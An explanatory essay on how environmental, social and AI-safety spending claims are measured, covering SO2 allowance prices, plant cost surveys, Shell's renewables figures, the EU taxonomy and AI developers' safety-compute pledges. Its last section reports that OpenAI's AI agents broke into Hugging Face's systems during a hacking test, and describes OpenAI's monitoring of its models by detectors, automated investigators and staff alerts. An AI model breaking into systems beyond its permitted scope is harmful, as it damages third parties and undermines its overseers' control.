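Coal plants that closed are harder to account for. A plant that shut because gas was cheap bought no mercury controls, so the EPA overestimated the number of plants that would need them. If a plant shut because of the rule, replacing its electricity was a cost of the rule that counts of equipment leave out. Many plants faced both pressures, and nobody can observe which of them would have stayed open without the rule.

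The forecast remained in official use after most of the money had been spent. In 2020 the EPA relied on it to withdraw its finding that the rule was "appropriate and necessary". The agency restored the finding in 2023, after concluding that the forecast had probably been too high by billions of dollars a year. Later evidence has made the $9.6 billion forecast hard to defend, but there is still no agreed figure for the actual cost.

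The EPA tightened the limits in 2024 and repealed the changes in February 2026, leaving the original limits in place. Its estimate of the savings from the repeal is a new forecast that covers only the 2024 changes. That forecast can't be checked against actual costs at plants that never had to meet the tighter limits.

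## Market prices and plant accounts as measures of environmental cost

The argument over the mercury rule has lasted partly because nobody has a measure of its actual cost that both sides trust. A firm's own cost figure is easy to dispute because outsiders cannot see what went into it. Economists and engineers have tried three other kinds of evidence: the price at which firms trade the right to pollute, the cost of the parts a rule requires manufacturers to add, and the effect of environmental spending on a plant's total costs.

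### What an allowance price measures

In 1990 Congress created a market in allowances to emit sulphur dioxide, a gas from coal-fired power plants that causes acid rain. *The SO2 Allowance Trading System* (Schmalensee and Stavins, 2012) describes how it worked. The government gave plants a limited number of allowances, each good for one ton. Plants that needed more had to buy them, and plants with spare allowances could sell them or save them for later years. From 1995 to 1999 the limits covered the 263 most polluting generating units, and a second phase extended them to about 3,200. Monitors measured emissions continuously, and the fine was $2,000 for each excess ton, so nearly every plant complied.

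Trading reveals the marginal cost of cutting pollution, which is the cost of removing one more ton. Suppose an allowance to emit one ton sells for $150. A plant that can remove a ton for $100 gains by removing it and selling the allowance. A plant that would spend $400 to remove its next ton gains by buying an allowance instead. Both have reason to adjust until the next ton costs each about $150. A company that sells allowances for $150 would not do so if it believed its own claim to a regulator that removing a ton costs $1,000.

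The allowance price is a good measure of cost only if plants respond to it. Schmalensee and Stavins report that marginal costs varied widely between plants in at least the first two years. Some plants were therefore paying more to remove a ton than an allowance would have cost. Possible reasons include poor information and state regulations that restricted power companies.

Even in a perfect market, the price does not show the total cost. Suppose a plant can remove five tons of pollution, the first for $30 and the others for $60, $90, $120 and $150. At a price of $150, it removes all five and spends $450. Multiplying the price by the number of tons overstates that cost as $750.

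The same multiplication can also give a figure that is too low. A scrubber, which removes sulphur dioxide from a power station's exhaust gas, might cost $30 million a year in loan repayments and $6 million a year to run, and remove 100,000 tons a year. Once the scrubber is in place, running it costs $60 per ton removed, so the owner will keep running it when allowances sell for $150. Multiplying that price by the tons removed gives a cost of $15 million a year, but the owner is paying $36 million.

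A researcher can learn more from a series of prices than from a single one. Harrington and colleagues describe how James Hammitt used CFC prices this way. As the government issued fewer permits, the price rose, and each new price showed the cost of the latest cut. Adding up the costs of successive cuts gives an estimate of the total cost.

### Forecasts of $1,500 and a price of $150

Early industry forecasts put the cost of removing sulphur dioxide as high as $1,500 a ton. Allowances sold for about $75 in 1997 and about $150 by the start of 1999. Carol Browner, then head of the EPA, and others took the gap as evidence that cost forecasts are too high.

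The comparison makes the error look larger than it was. The $1,500 figure was the top of the industry's range, while the allowance price reflects only the cost of cutting one more ton. Harrington and colleagues cite a 1998 study by Smith and others that found comparisons for this programme often confused marginal with average costs and short-run with long-run costs.

The EPA's 1990 forecast of first-phase costs was too high per ton but about right in total. Power companies had spent heavily on scrubbers and removed more sulphur dioxide than required so they could bank allowances for the second phase. Anyone who looked only at the allowance price would have missed this spending.

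Researchers still disagree about the programme's total cost, even though allowance prices are public. Schmalensee and Stavins give a range of $0.5 billion to $2 billion a year. Power plants' annual emissions fell by 5.7 million tons between 1990 and 2004. Multiplying that by the 2004 auction price of $273 a ton gives about $1.6 billion, but this figure includes cuts that would have happened without the programme and assumes that every ton cost as much to cut as the most expensive one.

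### Cheap coal and better scrubbers

Part of the fall in cost came from cheaper rail transport of coal. A federal commission set rail freight rates until two laws, in 1976 and 1980, let railway companies set their own. The coal that is cheapest to mine and lowest in sulphur in the United States comes from the Powder River Basin in Wyoming and Montana, but the basin is far from most coal-fired power stations. The average cost of sending this coal by rail to power stations in the Midwest more than halved between 1979 and 1993.

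For some plants, this coal became the cheapest fuel whether or not they had to cut pollution. Emissions from plants in the programme were already falling between 1985 and 1993. According to Schmalensee and Stavins, rail deregulation accounted for about a third of the emissions cuts in the programme's early years, and the programme for the rest.

Engineers also found that older boilers could burn more low-sulphur coal than expected. The original estimates assumed that it could make up only 5 per cent of the mixture, but trials and minor modifications at some plants raised the share to 40 per cent.

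Scrubbers improved too. Forecasters had expected them to remove 80 to 85 per cent of the sulphur dioxide and to work about 85 per cent of the time, but typical scrubbers removed about 95 per cent and worked more than 95 per cent of the time. A plant that kept burning coal while its scrubber was out of order would therefore have removed about 90 per cent of its emissions over a year, rather than the roughly 70 per cent implied by the forecasts. If the scrubber cost the same, this lowered the cost of each ton removed by more than a fifth.

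These changes explain much of the fall without assuming that the industry was dishonest, though they do not rule that out. Rail freight rates had been falling for a decade by 1990, so forecasters had less excuse for overlooking them than for overlooking the new coal mixtures.

The market also helped keep costs down, because a rule requiring scrubbers everywhere would have stopped plants from complying by burning cheap coal. Estimates of how much the programme saved compared with more prescriptive rules range from 15 to 90 per cent, partly because researchers compared it with different hypothetical rules.

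### When prices change for other reasons

Allowance prices later rose and fell much faster than the cost of removing sulphur dioxide could have changed. In 2005 the EPA issued a rule that would have required plants in many eastern states to hand over more allowances for each ton they emitted. Companies could bank existing allowances for use under the new rule, so the auction price rose from $273 in 2004 to $703 in 2005. It passed $1,200 later that year, after hurricanes damaged gas supplies and track failures disrupted deliveries of low-sulphur coal.

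A court struck down the rule on 11 July 2008, and the price of an allowance fell from $315 to $115 that day. It fell because companies expected to need fewer allowances, not because scrubbers had become cheaper. At the 2012 auction an allowance sold for 56 cents. By then new state limits had removed most of the demand for national allowances, so the price was almost useless as a measure of the cost of cleaner power stations.

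Ordinary product prices are even harder to interpret. The EPA forecast that removing lead from petrol would cost refiners about $600 million a year. World oil prices then collapsed, which hid whatever effect the rule had on the price of petrol.

An allowance price works best as a guide to environmental cost when every allowance is the same, someone measures how many each firm uses, and the rules don't change. The sulphur dioxide market met all three conditions for about a decade.

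### Pricing the parts

Many rules create nothing that firms can trade. If a rule changes a manufactured product, engineers can estimate the rule's cost with a teardown, which does not require the manufacturer's accounts. They take apart one product that meets the rule and a similar one that does not, list the parts that differ, and work out the cost of making each part based on the materials, labour and machine time it requires.

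Suppose a car meets a new emissions standard with a larger catalytic converter that adds $50, an extra sensor that adds $20 and better fuel seals that add $10, for a total of $80 in parts. The manufacturer can fairly object that this total leaves out design, testing, new factory tools and warranty repairs, which are real costs even though they are not part of the price of any component.

The dispute over California's low-emission vehicle standard shows how much this objection can matter. If a teardown had found $80 of extra parts, the regulator's forecast of $114 per car would have left $34 for indirect costs such as these, and the industry's forecast of $788 would have left $708. Both sides would then have known that they were arguing about indirect costs, but they would still have needed evidence on them.

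Indirect costs per car depend on sales. A company that spends $200 million on design and new tools adds $1,000 to the cost of each car if it sells 200,000, but $100 if it sells 2 million. Engineers who add a standard percentage for indirect costs are therefore assuming a level of sales, and the manufacturer may have better information about sales than they do.

Some parts also serve more than one purpose. Computerised fuel injection, for example, reduces emissions, saves fuel and needs less maintenance. A teardown can show the price of the injection system, but not how much of that joint cost to attribute to reducing emissions.

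Teardowns suit cars because manufacturers build large numbers to the same design. They would have been much less useful for sulphur dioxide, because no single list of parts could have represented the cost of compliance. About half the generating units in the first phase relied mainly on switching or blending coal, and only about a tenth installed scrubbers. Teardowns also need a product that already meets the rule, and there may not be one while officials are still debating the rule.

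### What the Census Bureau asked plants

The US Census Bureau collected broader evidence through its Pollution Abatement Costs and Expenditures survey. It asked a sample of manufacturing plants what they spent on pollution control, including equipment, labour, materials and energy. The bureau ran the survey from 1973 to 1994, stopped for lack of money, and later revived it.

A plant manager can read the cost of a chimney filter from an invoice, but it is harder to say how much of the cost of a new production line is environmental spending. Morgenstern and colleagues explain that the older questionnaire asked managers to compare their spending with what they would have spent without environmental regulation. They doubted that managers could answer. A plant might have controlled some of its pollution anyway, to avoid lawsuits or stay on good terms with its neighbours.

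For the 2005 survey, the U.S. Census Bureau (2006) told plants to include only spending whose primary purpose was environmental protection. This test is easier to apply than measuring incremental cost, but it can give a different answer. Suppose a paper mill needs a new boiler and pays $24 million for a clean one instead of $20 million for a dirty one. The incremental cost of the cleaner boiler is $4 million. But a boiler's main purpose is to make steam, so a manager who applied the primary-purpose test to the whole purchase would report nothing.

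The U.S. Census Bureau's *Pollution Abatement Costs and Expenditures* put manufacturers' capital spending on pollution control at $5.9 billion in 2005. The trade news site edie reported that the survey covered about 20,000 plants and also found $20.7 billion in operating costs. The Bureau had reported capital spending of $5.8 billion for 1999, but the questionnaire changed between the two surveys, so the similar figures don't reliably show that spending was stable.

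According to the EPA, contractors tried the redesigned questionnaire at 18 plants and compared the answers with independent cost estimates, before the Census Bureau tested it on 2,000 more. Most surveys lack such a comparison, which helps show whether managers understand the questions, but 18 plants are too few to show whether an entire industry answers them accurately.

### Two tests of what plants report

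A plant's reported environmental spending may understate the cost of a rule if the rule also slows production, takes up managers' time or discourages the plant from buying better equipment. It may overstate the cost if the spending has other benefits. For example, a mill that shuts down for a week to install pollution controls can replace worn machinery at the same time. If the mill counts the whole shutdown as an environmental expense, it overstates the cost of the rule.

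Joshi, Krishnan and Lave (2001), in *Estimating the hidden costs of environmental regulation*, tested whether accountants had recorded environmental costs under other headings. They used data from 55 steel mills to estimate how total costs rose with the environmental costs visible in the accounts. They found that each extra $1 of visible cost went with $10 to $11 of extra total cost, which implies that $9 to $10 was hidden elsewhere. They also interviewed corporate managers and plant accountants. Interviews can help show that accountants put environmental costs under other headings, but they are less able to confirm a figure as high as $9.

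Morgenstern and colleagues used Census data on plants in 11 industries. Their test asks what happens to a plant's other costs when it reports another dollar of environmental spending:

change in total cost = $1 + change in other costs

When a plant reports $1 of environmental spending, the true cost depends on how that spending changes its other costs. If they stay the same, the reported figure is accurate. If they rise by $2, the true cost is $3, and if they fall by $1, it is zero.

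The researchers calculated this in two ways. Their preferred version allows each plant its own normal level of costs, so it relies on changes within the same plant over time. The other pools the data and also compares plants with one another. The table shows the estimated rise in total cost for each extra dollar reported in the four industries that spent most on pollution control.

| Industry | Changes within each plant | Pooled data |
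|---|---|---|
| Pulp and paper | $0.38 | $0.92 |
| Plastics | $1.38 | $0.87 |
| Oil refining | $1.59 | $2.56 |
| Steel | $0.93 | $2.98 |
| Weighted average | $0.73 | $1.57 |

In the preferred version, the difference from $1 is statistically significant only for pulp and paper. The pooled version shows significant hidden costs in oil refining and steel.

### Why the tests disagree

Comparing different plants can make the costs of inefficiency look like costs of regulation. Suppose two steel mills have the same output. The old mill spends $3 million a year on pollution control and $120 million on everything else, while the new mill spends $1 million and $100 million. The old mill spends $2 million more on pollution control and $20 million more on everything else, so the comparison suggests that each dollar of reported environmental spending comes with $10 of hidden environmental cost. But the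 old mill's other costs may be higher simply because its furnaces are old. If a stricter rule raised its pollution control spending to $4 million and its other costs stayed at $120 million, the rule would have added no hidden cost.

For this reason, Morgenstern and colleagues prefer to follow each plant over time. In steel, this choice explains the difference between $0.93 and $2.98, but not the gap between $2.98 and the $10 to $11 that Joshi and colleagues found.

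Another likely reason is the form of the equation. Morgenstern and colleagues describe a 1997 steel study by Joshi, Lave and two others, which produced a similar range of $7 to $12. That study compared percentage changes and found that a 1 per cent rise in environmental spending went with a 0.3 per cent rise in total cost. This implies that each extra dollar of environmental spending raises total cost by $10 at a mill where such spending is 3 per cent of total cost, and by $30 where it is 1 per cent. The mills that spend the smallest share of their costs on pollution control would therefore have the largest hidden cost per dollar. Morgenstern and colleagues found this implausible, and their own equation assumes that the hidden cost per dollar is about the same at every plant in an industry.

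Their method has weaknesses too. If strict rules for new equipment lead a mill's owner to keep its old furnaces, the extra cost of running them is a hidden cost of regulation, which a test that treats the mill's age as fixed can miss. Differences between plants were also up to 20 times as large as changes within them, so following each plant over time leaves much less information to work with.

Errors in the reported figures matter more when there is so little variation. Morgenstern and colleagues reply that random errors would pull their estimates of the change in other costs towards zero, so such errors could not have created the savings they found in pulp and paper. This is a good defence of the pulp and paper result, but it is less reassuring for steel, where random errors would tend to produce an estimate close to zero even if there were real hidden costs.

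The estimates are also imprecise. For steel, the margin of error runs from about 1 cent to $1.85 of total cost per reported dollar, which excludes $10 if the method is sound. For oil refining it runs from $0.43 to $2.75, so reported spending there could be much too high or too low. In the seven industries that spent less on pollution control, the preferred version found average hidden costs of $2.39 per dollar, with almost $20 in car manufacturing. The researchers thought their model probably did not suit these industries. They may be right, but the results limit how far anyone can extend the findings from the four larger ones.

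Both tests depend on how plants label their spending. Raguin (1992) noted that steelmakers had no agreed system of environmental accounting and that even plants in the same country differed on what counted as pollution control. This can distort comparisons between mills. Following one mill over time avoids the problem only if the mill keeps the same definition. Suppose it starts to label $1 million a year of ordinary furnace maintenance as environmental. Its reported environmental spending rises by $1 million, its other costs fall by $1 million, and its total cost stays the same. In the test, the new environmental spending would then appear to have paid for itself, although only the label had changed.

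## Company reports of green and social spending

The Census Bureau kept each plant's answers confidential, so a steel mill had little to gain by relabelling its furnace maintenance as environmental spending. A company that publishes its green spending has more reason to define it broadly. Disputes over these reports have mostly been about which spending belongs in the category, the first of the five parts of a cost claim, and less about whether the company spent the money.

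### Shell's two figures for 2021

The oil company Shell made capital investments of $19.7 billion in 2021, of which $2.4 billion, or 12 per cent, went to a division called Renewables and Energy Solutions. Global Witness' *Complaint requesting an investigation into apparent greenwashing by Shell plc* (2023) asked the SEC to examine whether Shell's reporting of this spending misled investors. The campaign group, which owned Shell shares, calculated that only $288 million had gone on renewable energy such as wind and solar.

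Both figures came from Shell's annual report. The $288 million was in a separate disclosure under the EU taxonomy, a European law that defines green activities. It covered solar power, wind power, and the installation and repair of renewable energy equipment. Global Witness divided that amount by Shell's total capital spending.

| Shell's capital spending in 2021 | Amount | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
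| Oil and gas production and liquefied gas | $12.0 billion | 61% |
| Renewables and Energy Solutions | $2.4 billion | 12% |
| Wind, solar and related equipment | $288 million | 1.5% |

According to *Business and property*, a chapter of Shell's annual report, the division also traded gas and electricity, sold both to homes and businesses, charged electric vehicles, stored electricity, made hydrogen and dealt in carbon credits. Some of these activities plainly involve fossil fuels, while others may help to replace them.

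The complaint does not show how much of the other $2.1 billion was spent on gas. It cites an estimate that renewable power generated by Shell made up only 4 per cent of the electricity the company delivered in 2021. But a company can trade a lot of gas and electricity without building much, so its sales are a poor guide to its capital spending. Only Shell could supply the breakdown, which it had not published.

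Shell objected that the taxonomy figure gave an incomplete picture of its low-carbon work because it excluded trading, joint ventures and early-stage businesses. The point about joint ventures has some merit, since Shell owned only 1.2 of the 2.8 gigawatts of capacity at its operating wind and solar sites at the end of 2021. But even if Shell's true spending on wind and solar had been three times the $288 million, it would have been 4.4 per cent of the total, far below 12 per cent.

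A single year's figure can also be misleading. Bousso (2023) reported in *Activist group accuses Shell of misleading investors on renewables* that Shell bought the Indian renewable energy company Sprng for $1.55 billion in 2022. The price was more than five times the wind and solar figure for 2021.

### Shell's reply and the SEC

Shell said it was confident that its disclosures met all SEC requirements. It also pointed out that its quarterly and annual reports defined the division as including gas, according to Aberdeen Business News' *Global Witness lodges greenwashing complaint against Shell to US financial regulator*. That definition is a good answer to the charge that Shell hid the gas business, but it doesn't address the complaint that investors couldn't tell how large the business was.

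Some readers misunderstood the label. The New York Times reported in 2021 that Shell planned to spend $2 billion to $3 billion a year on "renewable energy like wind and solar as well as clean power facilities", but that was the budget for the whole division. Shell's *Integrated power* may have added to the confusion by giving the $2.4 billion just after stating that the company could become a leading provider of clean power.

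Global Witness also argued that the division might break accounting rules, which require a company to report its business in the same segments that its managers use to run it. One executive was responsible only for renewable generation, while another ran a group of businesses dominated by gas and trading. The SEC could have tested this argument by asking which figures Shell's chief executive regularly received in internal reports, which outsiders can't see.

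Global Witness addressed its complaint against Shell to the SEC's task force on climate and on environmental, social and governance (ESG) matters. The SEC declined to comment, and Mathis and Weinstein (2023), in *Shell Accused of Greenwashing by Climate Group in SEC Claim*, noted that the agency may decide not to pursue such complaints. In September 2024 the SEC confirmed that it had shut the task force within the past few months, according to *ESG Enforcement* (2024). A spokesperson said the strategy had been effective and that the group's expertise had spread to other staff, according to McGinnis, Roy and Raine (2024) in *Reading the tea leaves on the SEC's disbanding of its enforcement ESG*.

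The SEC does not appear to have published any finding on the complaint, so the claim that Shell misled investors remains an allegation. The closure does not mean the SEC rejected the complaint, which Global Witness had also sent through the agency's general tip portal.

### What four oil companies said and spent

One company in one year is too little evidence to tell whether companies' green spending generally falls short of their green language. *The clean energy claims of BP, Chevron, ExxonMobil and Shell* (Li, Trencher and Asuka, 2022) compared the four oil companies' words, plans and investments from 2009 to 2020.

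The researchers measured words by counting 39 terms, such as "climate" and "renewable", as a share of all the words in each annual report. They measured plans by scoring each company every year on 25 indicators. A company gained a point for a pledge or action that supported a move to clean energy, lost a point for one that hindered it, and got zero if its documents showed neither. They then collected figures on oil and gas production, earnings, reserves and capital spending, and on investment in clean energy.

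Green language increased most at BP and Shell. Shell's annual report used "renewable" 3 times in 2009 and 91 times in 2020. Scores for pledges also rose more than scores for actions. Yet none of the companies had invested enough in renewables to suggest a move away from fossil fuels. From 2010 to the third quarter of 2018, clean energy made up just over 2 per cent of BP's capital spending, 1.33 per cent of Shell's, and less than 0.25 per cent at each of the two American companies.

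Li and colleagues conclude that accusations of greenwashing appear well-founded. Their evidence shows that clean energy was a very small part of these businesses, but it is weaker on whether the companies kept their promises, because the clean energy spending figures stop in 2018 and many of the pledges came later. In February 2020, for example, BP announced that it aimed to reach net-zero emissions by 2050.

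The comparison of pledges with actions has problems too. Fourteen of the indicators measure pledges and disclosure and 11 measure actions, so a company that met every indicator would still score higher on pledges. Some of the "actions" are plans, such as a concrete strategy to reach net zero. A zero may mean only that a company didn't mention something it was doing.

Poor disclosure also limited the study. BP published its clean energy spending for seven of the 12 years and Shell for three, while Chevron and ExxonMobil never did. The researchers therefore took spending figures from outside sources and warned that these might mix research, business development and energy production. Shell's 1.33 per cent is not directly comparable with the 1.5 per cent in the later complaint, because much of it was biomass and carbon capture, which the $288 million did not include.

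The study does test one pledge directly. Shell had pledged to invest $1 billion to $2 billion a year in renewables from 2018 to 2020, but it disclosed a figure only for 2020, which was $0.9 billion. Li and colleagues describe this as less than half of what Shell pledged. It is less than half of the top of the range, but only 10 per cent below the bottom.

### Racial equity pledges in the United States

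Social spending pledges raise similar problems. After a police officer murdered George Floyd, a Black man, in May 2020, large American companies promised money to reduce racial inequality. The Washington Post examined pledges by the 50 most valuable public companies, using public statements and data that 44 of them provided. The Nation Thailand's *Corporate Americas $50 billion promise to confront racial justice* (2021) reprinted the results.

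The companies had pledged at least $49.5 billion. About $45.2 billion of this was loans and investments, from which the companies could profit, and more than half of that was mortgages. Only $4.2 billion was grants, some of which the companies would pay over as long as ten years.

The size of a loan is not its cost to the bank, though the loan can be valuable to a borrower who would otherwise not get one. JPMorgan Chase promised $8 billion for 40,000 home loans and offered some buyers grants of $5,000. If all 40,000 buyers received one, the grants would cost $200 million. The bank might also lose money on unpaid loans, but it expects to get most of the $8 billion back with interest.

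The bank described its lending as additional to what it already did. It promised $12 billion over five years, including refinanced mortgages, or $2.4 billion a year on top of the $8.7 billion it had lent to Black and Latino home buyers in 2019. An outsider can check whether such lending rises, but not how much it would have risen without the pledge. William Spriggs, chief economist of the trade union federation AFL-CIO, argued that banks should have been making these loans all along.

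Other companies made deposits. Netflix, for example, put $10 million into a Mississippi credit union as a three-month deposit that renewed automatically. The credit union could use the money to support lending, but Netflix still owned it and valued being able to withdraw it. Adding this deposit to a $10 million grant gives $20 million of "commitments", although only the grant has been given away.

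By August 2021, 37 companies had confirmed paying out at least $1.7 billion, or 3.4 per cent of the total pledged. Many pledges ran for five years or more, and seven companies wouldn't say how much they had paid, so the low share does not show that companies were breaking their promises. Two months earlier, Johnson (2021), in *Corporate America*, had cited a count of only $250 million spent out of $50 billion. Without a common list of payments, readers could not tell how much of the difference came from new spending and how much from different methods.

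Later pledges were not much easier to follow. *Following the money for racial justice*, by the consultancy McKinsey, analysed commitments from the 1,000 largest US companies and found that, for most of those made since 2021, the companies gave no breakdown of how they would use the money.

### The EU's legal definition

Both sides of the dispute took their figures from Shell, so an audit of Shell's arithmetic would not have ended it. They needed a shared definition of green spending, which the EU taxonomy is meant to provide.

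The taxonomy became law in 2020. An activity counts as green if it contributes substantially to at least one of six environmental goals, such as limiting climate change, and does no significant harm to the others. It must also pass detailed technical tests, and the company must meet minimum standards on matters such as human rights. For capital spending, the company then calculates:

green share = spending on qualifying activities ÷ all additions to long-lived assets that year

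The law defines both the numerator and the denominator of this fraction. The denominator includes assets the company gained by buying other businesses, and the company cannot raise its green share by leaving out an oilfield. If a company adds $1 billion of assets in a year, of which $100 million is a wind farm and the rest is oil wells, its green share is 10 per cent, whatever it calls the division that owns the wind farm.

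A company may also include in the numerator its spending under a formal plan to bring an activity up to the required standard, normally within five years. The numerator can therefore include money already spent on environmental improvements that are still only planned.

A legal definition can determine which figure a company has to report without ending the argument over what deserves to be called green. In 2022 the European Commission added some gas-fired power stations to the EU taxonomy, subject to limits on their emissions. Austria challenged the decision, and the EU's General Court rejected the challenge in September 2025, but people still disagree about gas. The taxonomy also counts the whole cost of a qualifying wind farm, even if the company would have built it anyway.

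A 2022 EU directive requires the companies it covers to obtain limited assurance of their sustainability reports, including the taxonomy figures. The accountant checks enough to say whether anything suggests a serious error. Reasonable assurance, the standard for financial accounts, requires more testing and ends with an opinion that the figures are right. The directive had allowed for a later move to reasonable assurance, but EU lawmakers dropped that plan when they agreed to simplify the rules in December 2025. They also limited mandatory reporting to companies with more than 1,000 employees and annual turnover above €450 million.

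Separate changes that took effect in January 2026 let companies skip assessing activities that together make up less than 10 per cent of their capital spending. Wind and solar made up about 1.5 per cent of Shell's capital spending in 2021. A company with a similar share could now leave wind and solar unassessed, as long as all the activities it skipped totalled less than 10 per cent. It couldn't then count that spending as green under the taxonomy, but it would no longer have to publish the kind of figure that Global Witness used to challenge Shell.

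### Tracing the money from green bonds

A green bond is a loan from investors that the borrower promises to spend on environmental projects. The borrower later publishes an allocation report, which lists the projects and how much each received. Since December 2024, companies have been able to use an official EU label if they put at least 85 per cent of the money into activities that meet the taxonomy's tests. An approved outside reviewer must also check the allocation. The label is voluntary, and many green bonds follow looser industry guidelines.

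A green bond's allocation report can show that the proceeds went to a wind farm, but not whether the company would have built the wind farm without the bond. Suppose a company plans to build a $500 million wind farm with its own cash and a $500 million gas plant with an ordinary bond. If it instead issues a green bond, spends the proceeds on the wind farm and uses its cash for the gas plant, the allocation report will be accurate, but the company will have built the same two projects it had already planned. Some green bonds also refinance projects that already exist.

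Studies of companies that issue green bonds give mixed results. *Corporate green bonds* (Flammer, 2021) found that issuers' environmental ratings rose and their carbon dioxide emissions fell after they sold the bonds. *Green bonds and carbon emissions* (Ehlers, Mojon and Packer, 2020) found that companies with green-labelled bonds did not necessarily have low or falling emissions overall. Flammer's result does not prove that the bonds paid for extra projects, because a company already planning to cut its emissions has good reason to issue green bonds.

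### A breakdown instead of a label

Shell could have narrowed its dispute without a new law by publishing what each part of the division spent. BP did something like this for 2021, when it reported capital spending of $1.56 billion on low-carbon energy and $3.18 billion on gas. BP's low-carbon category still included hydrogen and carbon capture, which Global Witness regards as false solutions when oil companies promote them. But readers who disagree with a category can leave it out if the company reports its cost separately, and the same would be true of AI safety spending.

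The Washington Post's breakdown showed that more than 90 per cent of the money in the racial equity pledges was loans and investments. It did not show how much the companies would eventually pay or how much of the lending was new. Nobody disputes Shell's $2.4 billion figure, but neither the SEC nor a court has decided whether the name "Renewables and Energy Solutions" misled investors about what the money was spent on.

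## AI developers' claims about safety spending

The best-known claims AI developers have made about safety spending are shares of compute rather than sums of money. A share is easy to misread because the total could be all of a company's compute, only what it uses for research, or only what it had on a particular date. Outsiders have tested these claims mainly through press interviews with unnamed insiders. Since October 2026 they have also had one developer's published accounts.

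### OpenAI's 2023 pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, and the researcher Jan Leike led it. OpenAI promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". In May 2024 both leaders resigned, and OpenAI disbanded the team.

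Days later, Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported that the team had never received close to that amount, citing about half a dozen people familiar with its work. They said that OpenAI's quarterly compute budgets gave the team far less than 20%, and that senior managers routinely refused the team's requests for extra chips between budgets. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

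All of these people spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs or their shares in the company. OpenAI's agreements with departing staff allowed it to take back their shares if they criticised it, though its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it had never tried to. Leike spoke on the record, writing after he resigned that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". His statement supports the claim of a shortage but not any particular percentage.

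According to the newsletter Tech Brew, a 2026 investigation by the New Yorker found that the team got only about 1 to 2 per cent, on OpenAI's oldest hardware. Tech Brew does not identify the source of that figure. The New Yorker used memos by Sutskever and notes by Dario Amodei, who now runs the rival developer Anthropic. Amodei's notes from his time at OpenAI cannot be the source, because he left about two years before the pledge. Some of the New Yorker's informants may also have spoken to Kahn, in which case the two reports are not fully independent.

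OpenAI responded to the charge in a 2024 letter to US senators, saying that the commitment had always covered safety work across the company over several years, not one team, and that it was still upholding the commitment.

The original announcement partly supports this reply. OpenAI called the new team its main research bet but also said it expected many teams to contribute. However, the announcement dedicated the compute to aligning superintelligent systems (making them behave as people intend). The letter described the purpose as "AI safety", which could also include teaching today's chatbots to refuse requests for bomb recipes. As with Shell's renewables division, the broader category makes the promise easier to keep.

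Most of the evidence that the Superalignment team did not get 20 per cent is anonymous, but it is fairly strong because OpenAI did not say in its reply that the team had. The evidence does not establish that OpenAI broke the pledge, since other teams' work may count towards the total and the four years do not end until July 2027.

### What 20 per cent could mean

One of Kahn's sources said nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20 per cent. The figure could have meant 20 per cent every year, 5 per cent a year for four years, or 1 to 2 per cent a year for three years and most of the compute in the fourth.

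The difference is large when a company is growing quickly. Suppose a developer has secured 100 units of compute when it makes the pledge, uses all 100 in the first year, and then triples its use every year. The table shows how much compute safety work would get under three interpretations of the pledge, with the share of that year's total use in brackets.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Four years |
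|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All compute used | 100 | 300 | 900 | 2,700 | 4,000 |
| 20 units in total, spread evenly | 5 (5%) | 5 (1.7%) | 5 (0.6%) | 5 (0.2%) | 20 (0.5%) |
| 20 units every year | 20 (20%) | 20 (6.7%) | 20 (2.2%) | 20 (0.7%) | 80 (2%) |
| 20% of each year's use | 20 (20%) | 60 (20%) | 180 (20%) | 540 (20%) | 800 (20%) |

The pledge covered only compute "secured to date", which fixed the total at the date of the announcement, so a developer could keep the promise by supplying 20 units. Someone who remembers the pledge as "a fifth of OpenAI's compute" would expect 800 units, 40 times as much.

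The New Yorker's figure of 1 to 2 per cent is also hard to judge without knowing what it is a percentage of. The team lasted less than a year, and spreading the 20 units evenly over four years would have given it 5 per cent in the first. If the whole pledge was for this team, a share of 1 or 2 per cent was well behind that pace. But it was consistent with a plan to supply most of the compute in the fourth year, and OpenAI had not published a schedule that ruled this out.

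If OpenAI counts compute in chips, it can meet the pledge with old ones, even though a new chip can do several times as much work. If it counts calculations, it would need more old chips than new ones to supply the same amount. The word "secured" could also include capacity that OpenAI had ordered but not yet received.

### The cost of monitoring OpenAI's models

In August 2026, OpenAI published an unrelated 20 per cent figure in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. It estimated that monitoring its most capable models uses roughly 20 per cent as much compute as the inference it covers. Inference means running a model to produce text or actions, rather than training it. OpenAI had expanded this monitoring after its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills in July.

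The monitoring system's detectors inspect the model's internal activity each time it produces a token (a word or part of one). They send anything suspicious to automated investigators, which use more compute to examine what the model did and the reasoning behind it. If the investigators find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system alerts staff, who are expected to pause the work unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

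OpenAI requires this monitoring when it tests models above a certain capability with tools such as a web browser, or trains them by trial and error to use such tools. For Astra, a new model that OpenAI thought might have critical hacking abilities, it requires monitoring whenever the model uses tools. The 20 per cent is therefore a share of the inference that is monitored, not of everything OpenAI runs. If a developer uses 1,000 units of compute and monitors 300 units of inference, monitoring uses 60 units, or 6 per cent of the 1,000.

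This claim is more precise than the 2023 pledge because it describes a system already in use and OpenAI specified which compute the percentage refers to. But OpenAI did not publish the amount of compute it monitors, so outsiders cannot convert the percentage into money. OpenAI also said the cost varied substantially between types of work. It had already monitored some of its models before August and did not say how much of the 20 per cent was new, so the incremental cost of the expanded system could be lower than that figure.

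The safety measures could also have cost more than the 20 per cent estimate suggests, because it leaves out several costs. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks, had engineers rebuild parts of its research systems, and said the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays". But not all of these costs are purely for safety, since a company whose agents have just broken into another firm's systems also has legal and commercial reasons to watch them more closely.

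OpenAI said it would not bill customers for the safety monitoring, according to *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI could still recover the cost through its ordinary prices.

### Anthropic's 6 per cent

In September 2026, Anthropic published a figure for safety research, which was about 6 per cent of the compute it used for AI research in a sample week in July, according to The Indian Express' *Claude now leads a quarter of Anthropic's work on next-generation AI*. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed developers' allocation of compute as one of three measures the public could use to follow their work.

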